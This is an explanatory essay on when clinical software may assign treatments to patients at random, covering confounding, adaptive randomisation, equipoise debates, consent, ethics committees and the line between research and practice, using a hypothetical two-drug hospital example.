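# When a clinical system may try treatments on patients: randomisation, equipoise, consent and oversight

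## What it means for a clinical system to experiment on patients

Doctors often have two or more accepted treatments for a condition and no good evidence about which works better. To find out, researchers have to compare patients who receive one treatment with patients who receive another. They usually do this in a clinical trial, a study in which chance decides who gets which treatment, the patients agree to take part, and an outside committee approves a written plan beforehand. In 2007 the US Institute of Medicine called for learning health systems, a broader approach in which ordinary care would continually produce evidence and change in response to it. *Learning health care systems* (Wouters, van der Graaf and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, reports that few attempts to build such systems had been completed, although hospitals already stored huge amounts of data from routine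 care.

Software that learns which treatment works best must sometimes give a patient the option that looks worse on the evidence so far. The question of when this is acceptable arises in ordinary care as well as in trials.

### Two drugs and an ordering system

A hypothetical hospital admits 1,000 adults a year with the same serious infection. Two licensed drugs, A and B, treat it and have similar prices, but nobody has compared them properly. Some of the senior doctors strongly prefer A and others B, though each group accepts that the other has its reasons. They all prescribe through a computer ordering system, which also records whether each patient has recovered thirty days later.

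The hospital could have that system do any of four things.

1. It could follow each doctor's habit. A patient gets A or B depending on who is on duty, and the results sit in the records for anyone who cares to analyse them.
2. It could run a trial with even odds and an end date. For two years the system makes a random draw for every patient who could safely take either drug, and the odds stay at 1:1 throughout (fixed randomisation). Then the draw stops, analysts compare the two groups, and the hospital adopts the better drug.
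3. It could run a trial in which the odds shift. The draw starts at 1:1, and as results come in the system tilts it towards whichever drug is doing better, to 60:40, say, and later to 80:20. Statisticians call this response-adaptive randomisation. This trial has an end date too.
4. It could keep learning indefinitely. The odds go on moving for as long as the hospital treats the infection. Even a drug that has fallen far behind might keep a minimum share of patients, an exploration floor, because bacteria grow resistant and last year's better drug may not be this year's.

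Real proposals come close to all of these. Wouters and colleagues sort learning health systems into four models. One only analyses the records of routine care, another only makes conventional research easier to join, a third embeds randomised trials in care, and a fourth uses an algorithm that guides treatment decisions and recalibrates itself on their outcomes. They also cite proposals for self-learning algorithms that would assign patients at random among the highest-ranking treatments, which is very nearly the hospital's indefinite learner. By their account, the records-only model adds mainly risks to privacy, while algorithm-guided care and embedded trials also add physical risks, since a patient may get a drug that proves harmful or less effective. Ordinary care already has risks of its own. If B is the worse drug, doctors who prescribe it out of habit will keep giving it to several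 hundred patients a year without finding out that it is worse.

### Why both drugs, and why by chance

A patient who recovers on treatment A might also have recovered on treatment B, or with no treatment. *The ethics of clinical trials* (Nardini, 2014) describes this as a missing counterfactual because no one can observe the same patient on the other treatment, so a second group of patients has to serve as the comparison. A hospital that gave A to everyone would learn how patients fare on A, but not whether they would have done better on B.

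When doctors choose by habit, the hospital still has two groups to compare, and 1,000 patients a year is a lot of data. The problem is how patients ended up in each group. Suppose the drugs work equally well, so that 90% of mild cases and 60% of severe ones recover on either drug. Suppose also that doctors tend to prescribe B when a patient looks very ill. A year's records might then look like this.

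| | Recovered on A | Recovered on B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 405 of 450 | 135 of 150 |
| Severe cases | 60 of 100 | 180 of 300 |
| All patients | 465 of 550 (85%) | 315 of 450 (70%) |

B looks about 15 points worse entirely because of which patients received each treatment. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science* attributes it to doctors' ordinary practice of treating more aggressively as the prognosis worsens. The paper makes an exception for side effects that nobody could foresee. A doctor who has no reason to expect a rash cannot take it into account when prescribing, so records can be as good as a trial for counting rashes.

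The bias can also run the other way. According to *Sensible Introduction of MR-Guided Radiotherapy*, patients who get access to an innovative treatment are usually fitter, better educated and better informed than those who do not, which makes the treatment look better than it is. An analyst who knows how severe each case was can correct the bias in the table above by comparing patients with similar severity. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* lists more refined methods of reducing the bias, but warns that routine data often capture disease severity incompletely. Analysts cannot adjust for what a doctor saw but did not record, however many patients the records cover.

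With a random draw, how ill a patient looks no longer affects which drug she gets. If a fair coin assigns the same 1,000 patients, each drug gets about 300 mild cases and 200 severe ones, so about 78% recover on each. The recovery rates can still differ by chance, but statisticians can calculate how much. With 500 patients per drug and no real difference between the drugs, the two rates would be within about 5 points of each other 95 times in 100. The coin also tends to balance differences between patients that nobody recorded. This works only if the doctor cannot guess the next draw, since otherwise she could hold a patient back until the drug she prefers comes up. The hospital can prevent that by having the system draw only after she has entered the patient.

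### Exploration and exploitation

Assigning drugs by chance deals with how to compare them, but not with how long to keep giving one that is falling behind. Suppose the system has results for 20 patients on each drug, and 16 have recovered on A and 13 on B. Giving the next patient A because the data currently favour it is called exploitation. Giving her B partly to learn more about B is called exploration. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, notes that the pair is also called "earn and learn". The two often conflict, because one drug may be more likely to help the current patient while the other would yield more information for treating later ones.

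A system that only exploits can lock in a mistake. Suppose B is slightly better, with 80% of patients recovering against 75% on A, but has had a bad start. Luck that bad or worse turns up about 9 times in 100. From patient 41 on, everyone gets A, and its recovery rate settles near 75%. The rate on B stays at 13 out of 20, or 65%, because nobody takes it any more and so no new results can correct the figure. Exploring would probably correct it, but some patients would have to take the drug with the poorer record. After patient 40, a rule that W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933, which sets the chance of giving each drug equal to the current probability that it is the best one, would still give B to roughly 15 patients in 100.

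When doctors prescribe by habit, each exploits his or her own beliefs and nobody explores on purpose. A trial with even odds explores heavily, since half the patients get the trailing drug until the end date unless someone stops the trial early. Shifting the odds towards the leading drug as the gap widens means fewer patients get the trailing one, but it can considerably reduce the trial's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2013), in *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials*, give this loss of power as a major reason why such designs are rare in practice. Berry points out that nothing learned after the last patient has any use, so the last patient in his models gets the drug with the higher expected success rate, but a system that learns indefinitely has no last patient.

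### Assigning or recommending, frozen or updating

So far the system has picked the drug itself, but it could instead suggest one and leave the order to the doctor. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, describes a spectrum in its glossary of digital health terms, from assistive AI, which only offers suggestions or information, to autonomous AI, which can decide without human intervention. The hospital's system could fall almost anywhere on that spectrum. Even if it only makes suggestions, a doctor who accepts 19 in 20 without much thought leaves most of the decision to the software.

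The difference matters in US law. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four criteria that software must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device. One is that its makers intend clinicians to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the recommendation. A recommendation that the system chose partly at random seems to fit this criterion poorly, because part of its basis is the random draw.

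Recommending also makes the drugs harder to compare. If doctors overrule the suggestion of A mainly for their sickest patients, comparing patients by the drug they took reintroduces confounding by indication. Comparing them by the drug the system suggested keeps the groups comparable but shrinks the measured difference. If doctors follow four suggestions in five and otherwise prescribe the other drug, a true 10-point gap is measured as about 6 points.

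Whether the software changes in use is a separate matter. A frozen model, which regulators call "locked", always gives the same output for the same inputs. A model that updates learns from new data during use, so a patient in November may get a different answer from an identical patient in March. The FDA noted in a 2019 discussion paper that the AI software it had cleared or approved until then was typically locked before it went on sale. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a middle way. The manufacturer submits a plan that sets out the changes it intends, its methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan in advance so that each change needs no new submission.

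Updating is different from exploring. A model that re-estimates every night from whatever doctors chose to prescribe updates constantly but never explores. Assigning treatment by coin flip explores without updating, because it keeps sending half the patients to the drug that has done worse so far. One existing scheme learns from patients without any random assignment. Wouters and colleagues describe the US Department of Veterans Affairs' precision oncology programme, in which an algorithm-aided process compares a lung cancer patient's biomarkers with data from earlier patients when the specialists' panel has no single recommendation. At the time of their description, the process ran under a study protocol, outside routine care.

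### Equipoise, consent and the committees

A doctor may not knowingly give a patient the worse treatment, so the usual justification for assigning treatments at random is uncertainty about which is better, and it matters whose uncertainty it is. Individual equipoise is one doctor's even uncertainty between treatments A and B. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, called this "theoretical" equipoise and thought it far too fragile to build trials on, since a hunch or the first pair of results is enough to end it. His alternative, clinical equipoise, exists when informed experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better for a given kind of patient. A consultant who is sure that A is better has no individual equipoise, but clinical equipoise can still hold if colleagues she considers competent prefer B. Freedman also required the trial to have a reasonable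 chance of settling the dispute.

London (2017), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, offers something close to a rule for choosing which treatments to include in the randomisation. A treatment is admissible if at least a reasonable minority of medical experts would recommend it for this patient; otherwise it must be excluded, however small its chance of being assigned. Treatments A and B both meet this test. Changing the odds between them is more contentious, because the study then seems to favour one treatment while still assigning people to the other. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* reports that objection and, like London, disputes the view of equipoise behind it. People seem to define equipoise in several different ways, so for *What do we talk about when we talk about “equipoise”?*, Dewar, Chevrier and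 colleagues (2023) interviewed 45 researchers, ethics board chairs and philosophers or bioethicists about trial ethics.

Consent is the patient's own permission. According to Nardini, it is valid only if the patient gives it voluntarily, is competent to give it, and has adequate information. In a trial, that information includes the fact that chance determines the treatment and that the purpose is to produce knowledge for others. Patients who believe their drug was chosen for their own benefit have what ethicists call the therapeutic misconception.

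A research ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) reviews a study before it starts and can refuse to approve it. Among other things, the committee looks for clinical equipoise. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* treats equipoise as necessary but not sufficient, because a physician-researcher also owes a duty of care to each patient who enrols.

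While a trial runs, a data monitoring committee independent of the investigators reviews interim results that they do not see, and can advise them to stop or change the trial. Freedman accepted that withholding these results from investigators keeps a trial free of bias, but doubted that it eases the doctor's conscience. He compared agreeing not to look at them to failing to call the laboratory for a patient's test results. The secrecy is also harder to keep when the odds of assignment shift towards the treatment that is doing better, because a doctor whose last ten patients were all assigned drug A can guess that it is ahead. A system that learns indefinitely would need a monitoring committee, or a substitute for one, for as long as it runs.

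These safeguards developed around trials, and which of them apply to software used in ordinary care depends partly on the formal line that regulators draw between research and practice. The hospital therefore has to decide which of the four options is acceptable and for which treatments. An option that is acceptable for two licensed drugs its doctors already prescribe every day may not be acceptable for a drug that most of them would refuse to give. The hospital also has to decide who must agree, which might be the patients, their doctors, a committee, or all of them.

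## The ethical argument: when chance assignment is compatible with a duty of care

A doctor who lets the hospital's system pick randomly between drugs A and B gives up choosing the drug for her patient. Much of the ethical literature on trials is about whether she can do that and still be acting as the patient's doctor.

### Fried on personal care

Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor, wrote about this conflict in *Medical Experimentation* (1974), when randomised trials were still fairly new. According to Dove's (2017) review of the 2016 edition, Fried held that patients have a right to personal care, and that their doctor owes them loyalty, the relevant facts, and attention to their particular circumstances.

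People often defended randomisation as a fair lottery, since every participant has the same chance of each treatment. Fried objected that even participants who get the better drug lose something, because nobody chose their treatment solely for their own good. Random assignment spreads that loss evenly but does not remove it. He also worried about deceit, since a patient may assume that her doctor picked the drug for her. Fried did not conclude that trials are unethical, but he wanted patients to know how their treatment would be chosen and to be free to refuse, even if medicine might advance more slowly as a result.

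Individual equipoise, which Fried called simply equipoise, seems to remove the conflict between chance assignment and the duty of care, because a doctor who cannot say which drug is better does not knowingly disadvantage her patient by randomising. *Equipoise* (London, 2020) shows how demanding this standard is. Fried's doctor must weigh each possible benefit and harm by its probability and give the treatment with the better expected balance. If two drugs each have a 75% chance of helping but drug A would help more, she must give A. She may randomise only if the treatments come out exactly equal, which rarely happens when doctors have thought hard about the choice.

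The statistician Richard Royall, who interpreted the duty of care strictly, argued in *Ethics and Statistics in Randomized Clinical Trials* (1991) that the principle of personal care can make it difficult or impossible for a doctor to take part in a randomised study. He denied that such studies are the only scientifically valid way to settle disputes about treatment, and urged statisticians to improve non-randomised ones. His position is consistent, but it has a serious drawback wherever doctors choose drugs by how ill the patient looks and do not record everything they saw, because a difference in outcomes may then reflect how ill the patients were rather than which drug they received.

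### Freedman's change of standard

Freedman accepted that a trial needs equipoise but thought Fried's version would stop nearly every trial. Investigators tend to become uneasy late in a study, when the result is just short of statistical significance. But he argued that the last pair of patients adds no more to the statistical conclusion than the first pair did, so an investigator with qualms about enrolling patients near the end should logically have had them after the first two results.

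Individual equipoise also depends on how the data happen to be presented. Two survival curves may look clearly different on one scale and much the same on another. Individual equipoise is hard to define for realistic choices, where a doctor weighs effectiveness against side effects and reliability, because an exact balance would need a common unit for all three. Freedman also had a practical case in mind, a breast cancer trial that closed because it could not recruit enough patients. The investigators attributed much of the difficulty to doctors who already preferred one of the treatments.

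Other writers had proposed weakening the duty to give the best treatment. One suggestion was that a patient's own values might restore the balance between the treatments, so that her agreement would make the trial acceptable. Freedman answered that a doctor who thinks a treatment inferior for a patient should not offer it, even if she would accept it. Another suggestion was that most people would give up a modest expected benefit so that others could learn something. Freedman doubted that enough very ill patients would. One writer wondered whether only conscripting patients could justify existing practice, but Freedman thought even conscription would scarcely justify it.

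Clinical equipoise depends on uncertainty in the expert community rather than in one doctor, and it takes more evidence to end. Early results that favour treatment A do not end it if they are too weak to change the community's judgement. It ends when the people who can see the results believe that no open-minded clinician who knew of them would still favour treatment B. That can happen well before the planned end of the trial, or for only one group of patients within it.

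Freedman imagined an ethics committee asking the investigators which drug they would want for their own families. Even if they named one without hesitation, he thought the trial could still go ahead. He reasoned that a doctor is licensed for having acquired knowledge the profession has validated, not for guessing well, and that a court would judge her conduct by comparing it with what other doctors do. But he thought she might have to tell the patient about her preference if it was definite and based on more than a hunch.

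This defends trials against the first pair of results, but it answers only part of Fried's complaint. Freedman shows that the patient will get a drug that competent doctors prescribe. Fried was also concerned with how the drug is chosen, and in a trial it is still chosen at random.

### London's argument about the odds

Freedman wrote about trials in general and did not discuss changing the odds of being assigned each treatment as results come in. London, in his 2017 article, starts from the principle that nobody may knowingly give a person a treatment credibly believed to be worse than another available one. From this he derives a rule he calls "no impermissible gambles". If it would be wrong to give a patient treatment C outright when A is available, it is also wrong to enter her in a draw that gives her even a 1% chance of C, because a patient who drew C would still get a treatment no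 competent doctor would have prescribed.

London then reasons in the other direction. If one consultant could properly prescribe A for a patient and another could properly prescribe B, both treatments are admissible, and giving the patient either one with certainty would be permissible. Choosing between them at random therefore always leads to a permissible treatment, whatever the odds, so 50:50, 80:20 and 99:1 are all compatible with clinical equipoise. London adds that a design that passes this test may still be bad for other reasons, such as low statistical power.

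The reasoning is valid if what matters is which treatment the patient receives. Someone who shares Fried's view can reject that condition. The consultant prescribes B because she judges it best for this patient, and perhaps her judgement makes the prescription acceptable. Nobody makes that judgement when the system assigns B at random. London replies that the patient receives no less care and concern than a doctor who favours B would have given.

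He also suggests that in an ideal health system, the odds of B would equal the chance that a patient randomly assigned to a doctor would get one who favours B. As evidence leads some doctors to stop favouring B, the odds of B fall, though no single person need ever have held a belief matching those odds.

Doctors can reasonably respond to the same evidence at different speeds. Suppose two doctors both preferred B before seeing the results from the hospital's first 40 patients, in which 16 of 20 recovered on A and 13 of 20 on B. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each doctor gives a patient she has treated herself the same weight as a patient in the trial.

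| | Own patients who recovered | After adding 20 trial patients per drug | Now prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor with less experience | A: 7 of 10; B: 8 of 10 | A: 23 of 30 (77%); B: 21 of 30 (70%) | A |
| Doctor with more experience | A: 26 of 40; B: 32 of 40 | A: 42 of 60 (70%); B: 45 of 60 (75%) | B |

If the trial continued at the same recovery rates until each drug had 100 patients, the experienced doctor would also favour A, because his totals would be about 76% for A and 69% for B. Until then, an informed doctor still recommends B, so a patient randomly assigned to B gets the drug that doctor would have given him.

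Real software does not set its odds by counting how many doctors prefer each treatment. After those 40 results, Thompson's rule gives B to about 15% of patients, but the share of informed doctors who would still choose B may differ, and nobody needs to know it to run the rule. London describes an idealised system and says that its designers should represent enthusiasts and sceptics among real clinicians. But by his own argument, a mismatch between the odds and doctors' preferences would not make the odds impermissible, because any odds over admissible treatments are permissible. The account of communities mainly explains how the odds can be unequal while informed experts still disagree about which treatment is better.

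### Whether shifting the odds ends equipoise

Scott Saxman, a clinical researcher whose 2015 article both London and Sim quote, argues that an outcome-adaptive trial may start in equipoise but loses it when the first results come in and the trial begins to favour the better-performing treatment. From then on, he argues, it keeps assigning people to a treatment that is increasingly likely to prove inferior. Royall's version is stricter. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, quotes him as holding that once the evidence for A justifies lowering the odds of B, a doctor bound by personal care must give the next patient A "not just with high probability, but with certainty".

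London denies that the odds of assignment express any one doctor's belief. He thinks the critics treat the trial as if it were a single person and the odds were that person's beliefs. He admits that supporters of shifting odds encourage this when they describe the odds as an updated belief about which treatment is best. It would be strange for a single doctor who believed A was 80% likely to be better for her patient to give him B one time in five.

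Critics can try to bring back a single decision-maker by averaging experts' opinions. If 80% of experts favour A, they can argue, the medical community should be treated as one agent that leans towards A and ought to act on it. One of London's replies is that averaging can produce an agent that behaves in ways none of its members would. Suppose one expert thinks it 80% likely that A is better and, independently, 80% likely that today is hot in Beijing. Another puts both at 20%. Neither would let the weather influence a prescription. The average of their opinions starts at 50% for A. On learning that Beijing is hot, it rises to 68%, because the average now gives more weight to the expert who expected heat, and that expert also favours A. On a cool day it falls to 32%.

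Few people would want that agent to treat them, though the example is an objection only to this method of combining opinions. London's other replies matter more in practice. He argues that an average leaning towards A gives a doctor who favours B no reason to stop prescribing it, because she already knew that colleagues disagreed. He also thinks some persistent disagreement is useful, because a community that converges too quickly can settle on a wrong answer after a chance result.

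He then argues that if the trial stopped when the first results favoured A, some doctors would switch to A, and others would go on prescribing B outside the trial, where nobody would learn from it. This is a good argument for continuing a trial of the hospital's two licensed drugs, but it is weaker for a new drug that patients can get only in the trial, because stopping the trial would also stop the drug's use.

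Sim separates two readings of equipoise that explain much of the disagreement. On one, any data favouring one treatment disturb equipoise immediately and create a duty to respond. On the other, which he finds in London's article, equipoise lasts until the evidence is strong enough to convince the medical community. Bothwell and Kesselheim (2017), in *The Real‐World Ethics of Adaptive‐Design Clinical Trials*, likewise defend clinical equipoise as the standard for adaptive trials, and note that ethical arguments about these trials tend to rely on theoretical equipoise. Sim works out what follows from each reading without choosing between them.

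If early data create a duty to give patients A, shifting the odds towards A fulfils only part of it, because some patients still get B. The defence that most patients now get A appeals to total benefit across the group, which does not justify giving B to an individual patient. Sim also asks why evidence strong enough to divert some patients from B is not strong enough to stop the trial and divert all of them. Patients already taking B would seem to have the same claim to be moved. On this reading, Royall is right, and a trial with shifting odds is an uneasy compromise.

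If equipoise persists after early data, none of this follows, and Freedman's open-minded clinician provides at least a stopping point in principle. But then it is less clear why anyone should shift the assignment odds for the patients' sake. Sim finds London persuasive on unequal odds but is less satisfied with the reason for changing them. London treats early results as a forecast of how doctors will change their practice, and adjusts the odds to match. Hey (2019) argues in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* that while there is real uncertainty about which arm is better, nobody has reason to think that participants gain or lose by being assigned to one of them, so researchers should not advertise shifting odds as an advantage to participants. He finds equipoise easier to reconcile with designs that drop an arm once it is known to be inferior.

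London answers Saxman's charge that shifting the odds breaks the rules of equipoise, but he is less convincing when he argues that participants benefit from the shift. He argues that a person should prefer a design that gives her a better chance of getting the treatment that turns out to be superior. That makes sense for someone who has no opinion about A and B and is choosing between designs before any results exist. It makes less sense, halfway through the trial, to the experienced doctor in the table, who thinks B is better and so believes that each shift towards A makes her patients' prospects slightly worse. Anyone who tells her that the shift helps her patients is claiming to know more than clinical equipoise allows, and must then answer Royall by explaining why any patient still gets B. Trials of ECMO, an artificial lung for newborns, had already made that question very hard to avoid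 in the 1980s.

### Fairness between early and late patients

Saxman also objects, on grounds of justice, that patients who join a trial early carry more of its risk than otherwise similar patients who join later. If the chance of getting the better drug starts at 50% and reaches 80% by the 150th patient, that patient benefits from results that earlier patients supplied.

Sim considers a defence based on John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which a fair procedure makes any outcome fair. Every patient enters under the same rule, which uses the evidence available at the time. Sim is not reassured, because on other accounts of procedural justice, the distribution of outcomes matters too. Letting patients choose when to enter does not help much either. They cannot all wait for better odds, since someone has to enter first, and the sickest are least able to wait. Patients would also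 need to understand how the odds change, which complicates consent.

Christopher Palmer replied that medical progress simply means treating tomorrow's patients better than today's. Sim objected that when someone falls ill is a natural event, whereas the investigator sets the odds in a trial, so those odds need their own justification.

The distinction is real, but fixed randomisation also gives similar patients unequal chances. Sim reports an observation by Daryl Pullman and Xikui Wang that the last person enrolled in a trial with even odds has only a 50% chance of getting the better treatment, while the first patient treated after the trial ends has a much higher chance. Investigators chose that sudden jump too, when they set the end date. In a trial with shifting odds, the chance rises gradually instead. Someone who objects only to unequal chances among otherwise similar patients should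 object to both designs.

London's principle of equal regard requires that a study show no participant less care and concern in order to help others. He thinks this requirement is met because every participant gets a treatment that some expert community prefers for her. That sets a minimum, but Saxman is comparing patients, and two patients can both be above the minimum while one has better prospects. The minimum still matters a good deal in the hospital. The first patient in the trial has a 50% chance of each drug, and before the trial her drug depended on who was on duty. She helps improve later patients' prospects, and her own are not obviously worse than they were before the trial. Saxman's complaint is more serious when a patient joins by giving up a clearly good treatment she could have had outside the study.

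Sim points out that a late patient assigned to B, the drug that is doing worse, receives it when the evidence against it is strongest. His group's better odds don't help him, so including B has to be justified again as the results accumulate.

### Limiting risk instead

Some ethicists think it is a mistake to try to reconcile trials with a doctor's duty. Miller and Brody (2007), in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics*, argue that clinical equipoise conflates two principles: a scientific one, that a trial should address a question whose answer is unknown, and an ethical one, that nobody should be randomised to a treatment known to be inferior. They illustrate the difference with a trial of a new antidepressant against placebo. The trial satisfies the scientific principle because researchers may not know whether the new drug beats placebo. But it violates the ethical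 principle because established drugs are known to beat placebo, so the patients on placebo are getting an inferior treatment.

Miller and Brody also press the point that Freedman left open, which is that a doctor treating a patient is supposed to make an individual judgement about him. If it didn't matter whether she tossed a coin or knew which pill she was handing over, she would be little more than a machine for dispensing medicines. Miller and Brody think tossing the coin is perfectly ethical in a trial, so they conclude that investigators must have different obligations from doctors who are simply treating someone.

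Miller and Brody's most concrete argument concerns consistency. Trials often include blood draws, lumbar punctures or biopsies that don't benefit participants, and everyone accepts modest risks of this kind for the sake of knowledge. Defenders of equipoise have usually judged such procedures by one standard and treatments by another. Miller and Brody compare two studies of people with major depression. One leaves participants untreated for six weeks while researchers scan their brains, and the other gives some participants a placebo for six weeks to test a drug. The risk from going without treatment is the same in both, and the drug trial even offers a possible placebo effect. Yet a reviewer applying the double standard could allow the scanning study but would have to forbid the drug trial.

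They propose replacing equipoise with a framework based on avoiding exploitation. Research has the utilitarian purpose of benefiting future patients, and side constraints protect participants. A study that asks a worthless question or is badly designed must not expose anyone to even minor risk. A valuable question does not by itself justify a dangerous study, and researchers must also select participants fairly and obtain their consent.

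Annette Rid and Franklin Miller defend a closely related view in a published debate, Hey, London and colleagues (2017), in *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?*. They look at net risk, meaning risk to a participant that no potential clinical benefit to him offsets. Researchers would have to do four things:

- ensure that the trial has social value
- reduce risks to participants as far as is reasonable
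- show that potential benefit to participants, or the social value of the research, justifies the risks that remain
- respect an absolute upper limit on risk.

Rid and Miller object that investigators who follow equipoise sometimes stop trials early, when continuing would have given a definitive answer at acceptable risk.

Spencer Hey, Alex London and Charles Weijer reply that the alternatives to clinical equipoise involve equally difficult judgements and are less clear. If an alternative lets researchers withhold effective care, it is unclear how a doctor could in good conscience refer her patient to the trial. Patients would also need to be more altruistic than they would under clinical equipoise.

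London concedes more in his 2020 chapter than this reply suggests. He agrees that a doctor's duties are the wrong foundation, partly because the same study would then face different standards depending on whether a physician or an economist ran it. Doctors also help living donors give away a kidney, so they cannot have an absolute duty never to harm a patient's health. London instead bases the requirement on respect for participants as free and equal persons. If illness threatens someone's basic interests, they must get care no worse than what at least a reasonable minority of experts would regard as most beneficial.

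This version seems to answer the charge of inconsistency. An extra blood draw doesn't make a patient's treatment worse, but replacing an effective drug with placebo does. The brain-scanning study would appear to fail the same test as the drug trial, because its participants also go untreated. London achieves consistency, but only by forbidding research that Miller and Brody want to allow.

Both views allow the hospital to randomise between its two drugs, because competent doctors prescribe both and the answer would be useful. The views differ if B falls so far behind that no informed doctor would choose it, but the system still reserves 5% of patients for B in case bacterial resistance changes which drug works better. If recovery on B is 4 percentage points lower, about two of those 50 patients a year will fail to recover who would have recovered on A. A committee that limited net risk could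 weigh that harm against the value of an early warning about resistance. It might conceivably approve the exploration floor, although it might well refuse for a serious infection. Under London's rule, B is no longer admissible however useful the warning would be, so the system must assign no one to it.

### How equipoise fails

Clinical equipoise can be missing at the start of a study or disappear during it, and the difference matters for software that assigns treatment.

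The ethical argument for chance assignment fails if one of the options has no support in the expert community. Freedman's example was Laetrile, a discredited cancer treatment whose supporters put political pressure on researchers to test it. He thought a trial would be unethical when no experts supported the treatment. An exploration floor can produce the same situation late in a study that began properly, because it keeps assigning a drug to some patients after informed experts have all stopped supporting it. London concedes that it is hard to say when a minority of experts stops being reasonable, and that minorities sometimes turn out to be right. He thinks designers should decide in advance how they will judge whether a minority's view is still reasonable.

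Evidence from elsewhere can also settle the question. Hey, London and Weijer cite a review of 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. The reviewers found that the estimated effect had stabilised after the first 12 trials. They judged that attention to clinical equipoise could have prevented the other 52, which exposed thousands of patients to inferior care for little scientific gain. A learning system could easily repeat this mistake. If it updates only on its own hospital's results, it may treat the choice between A and B as open for years after a large trial abroad has settled it. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for reading the literature.

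When experts already know that two options are equivalent, giving a patient one rather than the other harms nobody, and Fried's tie is perfect. London uses this case against individual equipoise, because that standard would allow a study to run to completion precisely when nobody could learn anything from it. Freedman's second condition, that a successful trial should be able to resolve a real dispute, rules out such a study. Suppose a system that learns indefinitely has found, after 20,000 patients, that the two drugs are equally good to within a fraction of a point. Further random assignment would do patients little harm, but learning would no longer justify it. The hospital might reasonably keep monitoring for resistance, but it should say that this is a new question.

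Finally, there can be uncertainty about which treatment is better for patients in general but not for a particular patient. Charles Weijer and Paul Miller (not the Miller who wrote with Rid) argued that an ethics committee approves a study before anyone has enrolled, so it can establish equipoise only for a type of patient. They wanted the doctor to make a second check, under which she may offer enrolment unless she believes, on evidence that ought to convince her colleagues, that it would be medically irresponsible for this patient. London replies that if experts are polarised enough, every doctor will think one of the two drugs irresponsible and nobody will be able to enrol a patient, even though patients will still receive both drugs outside the trial.

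He proposes instead to judge admissibility patient by patient. If the kidneys clear drug B and a patient's kidneys are failing, she should enter the draw only if some informed experts would give her B. The hospital's system can apply this rule only if her record shows that her kidneys are failing, so a doctor who knows something the record omits needs a way to take a patient out of the draw.

Software that learns makes this failure more frequent. A model that uses age, kidney function and laboratory results will find groups in which one drug appears clearly better, even when the overall comparison is close. Some of those differences will be real, and Freedman allowed that results could end equipoise for a definable group while it continued for other patients. Some will be due to chance, because anyone who examines enough small groups will find a few large differences. The hospital needs a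 standard for separating real differences from chance ones that would persuade clinicians.

### Whether an algorithm can be one of the experts

Freedman and London wrote about disagreement among human clinicians. The answer that follows is one possible inference from their arguments to an algorithm's probability estimate.

The estimate should not be used to keep a treatment in the draw when no doctor supports it, even if the model gives that treatment a 3% chance of being best. A doctor who thought B had only a 3% chance of being best would prescribe A. Freedman also gave ethical weight to a preference only if it rested on evidence that was publicly presented and convincing to the clinical community. An estimate from a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect is closer to a hunch than to such evidence, however many patients' data it used.

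The estimate might instead be used to remove a treatment. Suppose the model estimates a 99% probability that A is better, and a group of doctors still prescribes B. Freedman's test depends on what open-minded clinicians would think if they knew the results, and these doctors may favour B only because nobody has shown them. Their disagreement would keep B admissible on a literal reading of clinical equipoise, but a hospital could then preserve that disagreement, and the appearance of equipoise, indefinitely by keeping the system's findings secret. Informed experts must therefore see the estimate and judge it as evidence. If none of them would still prescribe B after examining it, B is no longer admissible.

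One could object that this defers too much to human experts. A thoroughly tested model might predict outcomes better than the minority who favour B, and it seems odd that their preference can keep B available when the model's estimate cannot. The objection has some force, and would have more if the model's record had been checked in patients like these. Even then, the record would most naturally matter by persuading clinicians, as a good trial would. If some remain unpersuaded, the question is whether their minority view is still reasonable, which London says every account of equipoise has to face.

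Letting the model stand in for the community also calls for caution. London rejected the idea of one agent that pools everyone's opinions and acts on the result, and a single program that sets the odds in 200 hospitals comes close to that. When doctors disagree and one group is mistaken, the results of colleagues who treat patients differently may expose the error. An error in shared software would shift the odds in every hospital at once, leaving the doctors who might have noticed it with fewer patients on the other drug to compare.

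## Whether the limits change when care itself is the experiment

Clinical equipoise and the duties around it developed alongside trials, where a patient normally knows that she has joined a study. If the hospital's ordering system kept learning indefinitely, it would choose at random between drugs A and B for everyone who could take either, as part of their treatment. Some ethicists think the old rules suit this kind of care poorly and should be replaced. Others doubt that anyone has better rules to replace them with.

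### The Belmont line

In 1974 the US Congress set up a national commission on research with human subjects and asked it, among other things, to define the boundary between medical practice and research. The commission's Belmont Report, published in 1979 (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*), defined practice as intervention designed solely to enhance an individual patient's well-being, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defined research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis, permit conclusions and so contribute to generalisable knowledge, usually under a formal protocol with a stated objective.

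Under the Belmont Report, a treatment does not count as research just because it is new. A surgeon who tries an unusual operation because she thinks it will help her patient is still practising medicine. The report does say that radically new procedures should enter formal research early. It also says that a doctor can treat and study a patient at the same time, but that a committee should review any activity with an element of research in it. *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) calls the Belmont approach a "segregation model".

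Suppose the hospital admits a patient and its ordering system randomly assigns her drug A. She needs treatment, and good doctors prescribe A, so the order looks like practice. But the hospital randomised her treatment partly to find out which drug works better, so the order is not solely for her well-being. If the hospital also intends the answer to be useful beyond her case, the assignment looks like research, and the commission's rule requires a committee to review it.

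Software that never randomises is harder to classify as practice or research. A program might re-estimate each drug's effect every night and always recommend the one that is ahead. Each patient gets what the current data favour, so the hospital can call this practice. Yet, as Wouters and colleagues point out, its patients receive care based on newly generated hypotheses, which the system then tests and refines for the benefit of later patients.

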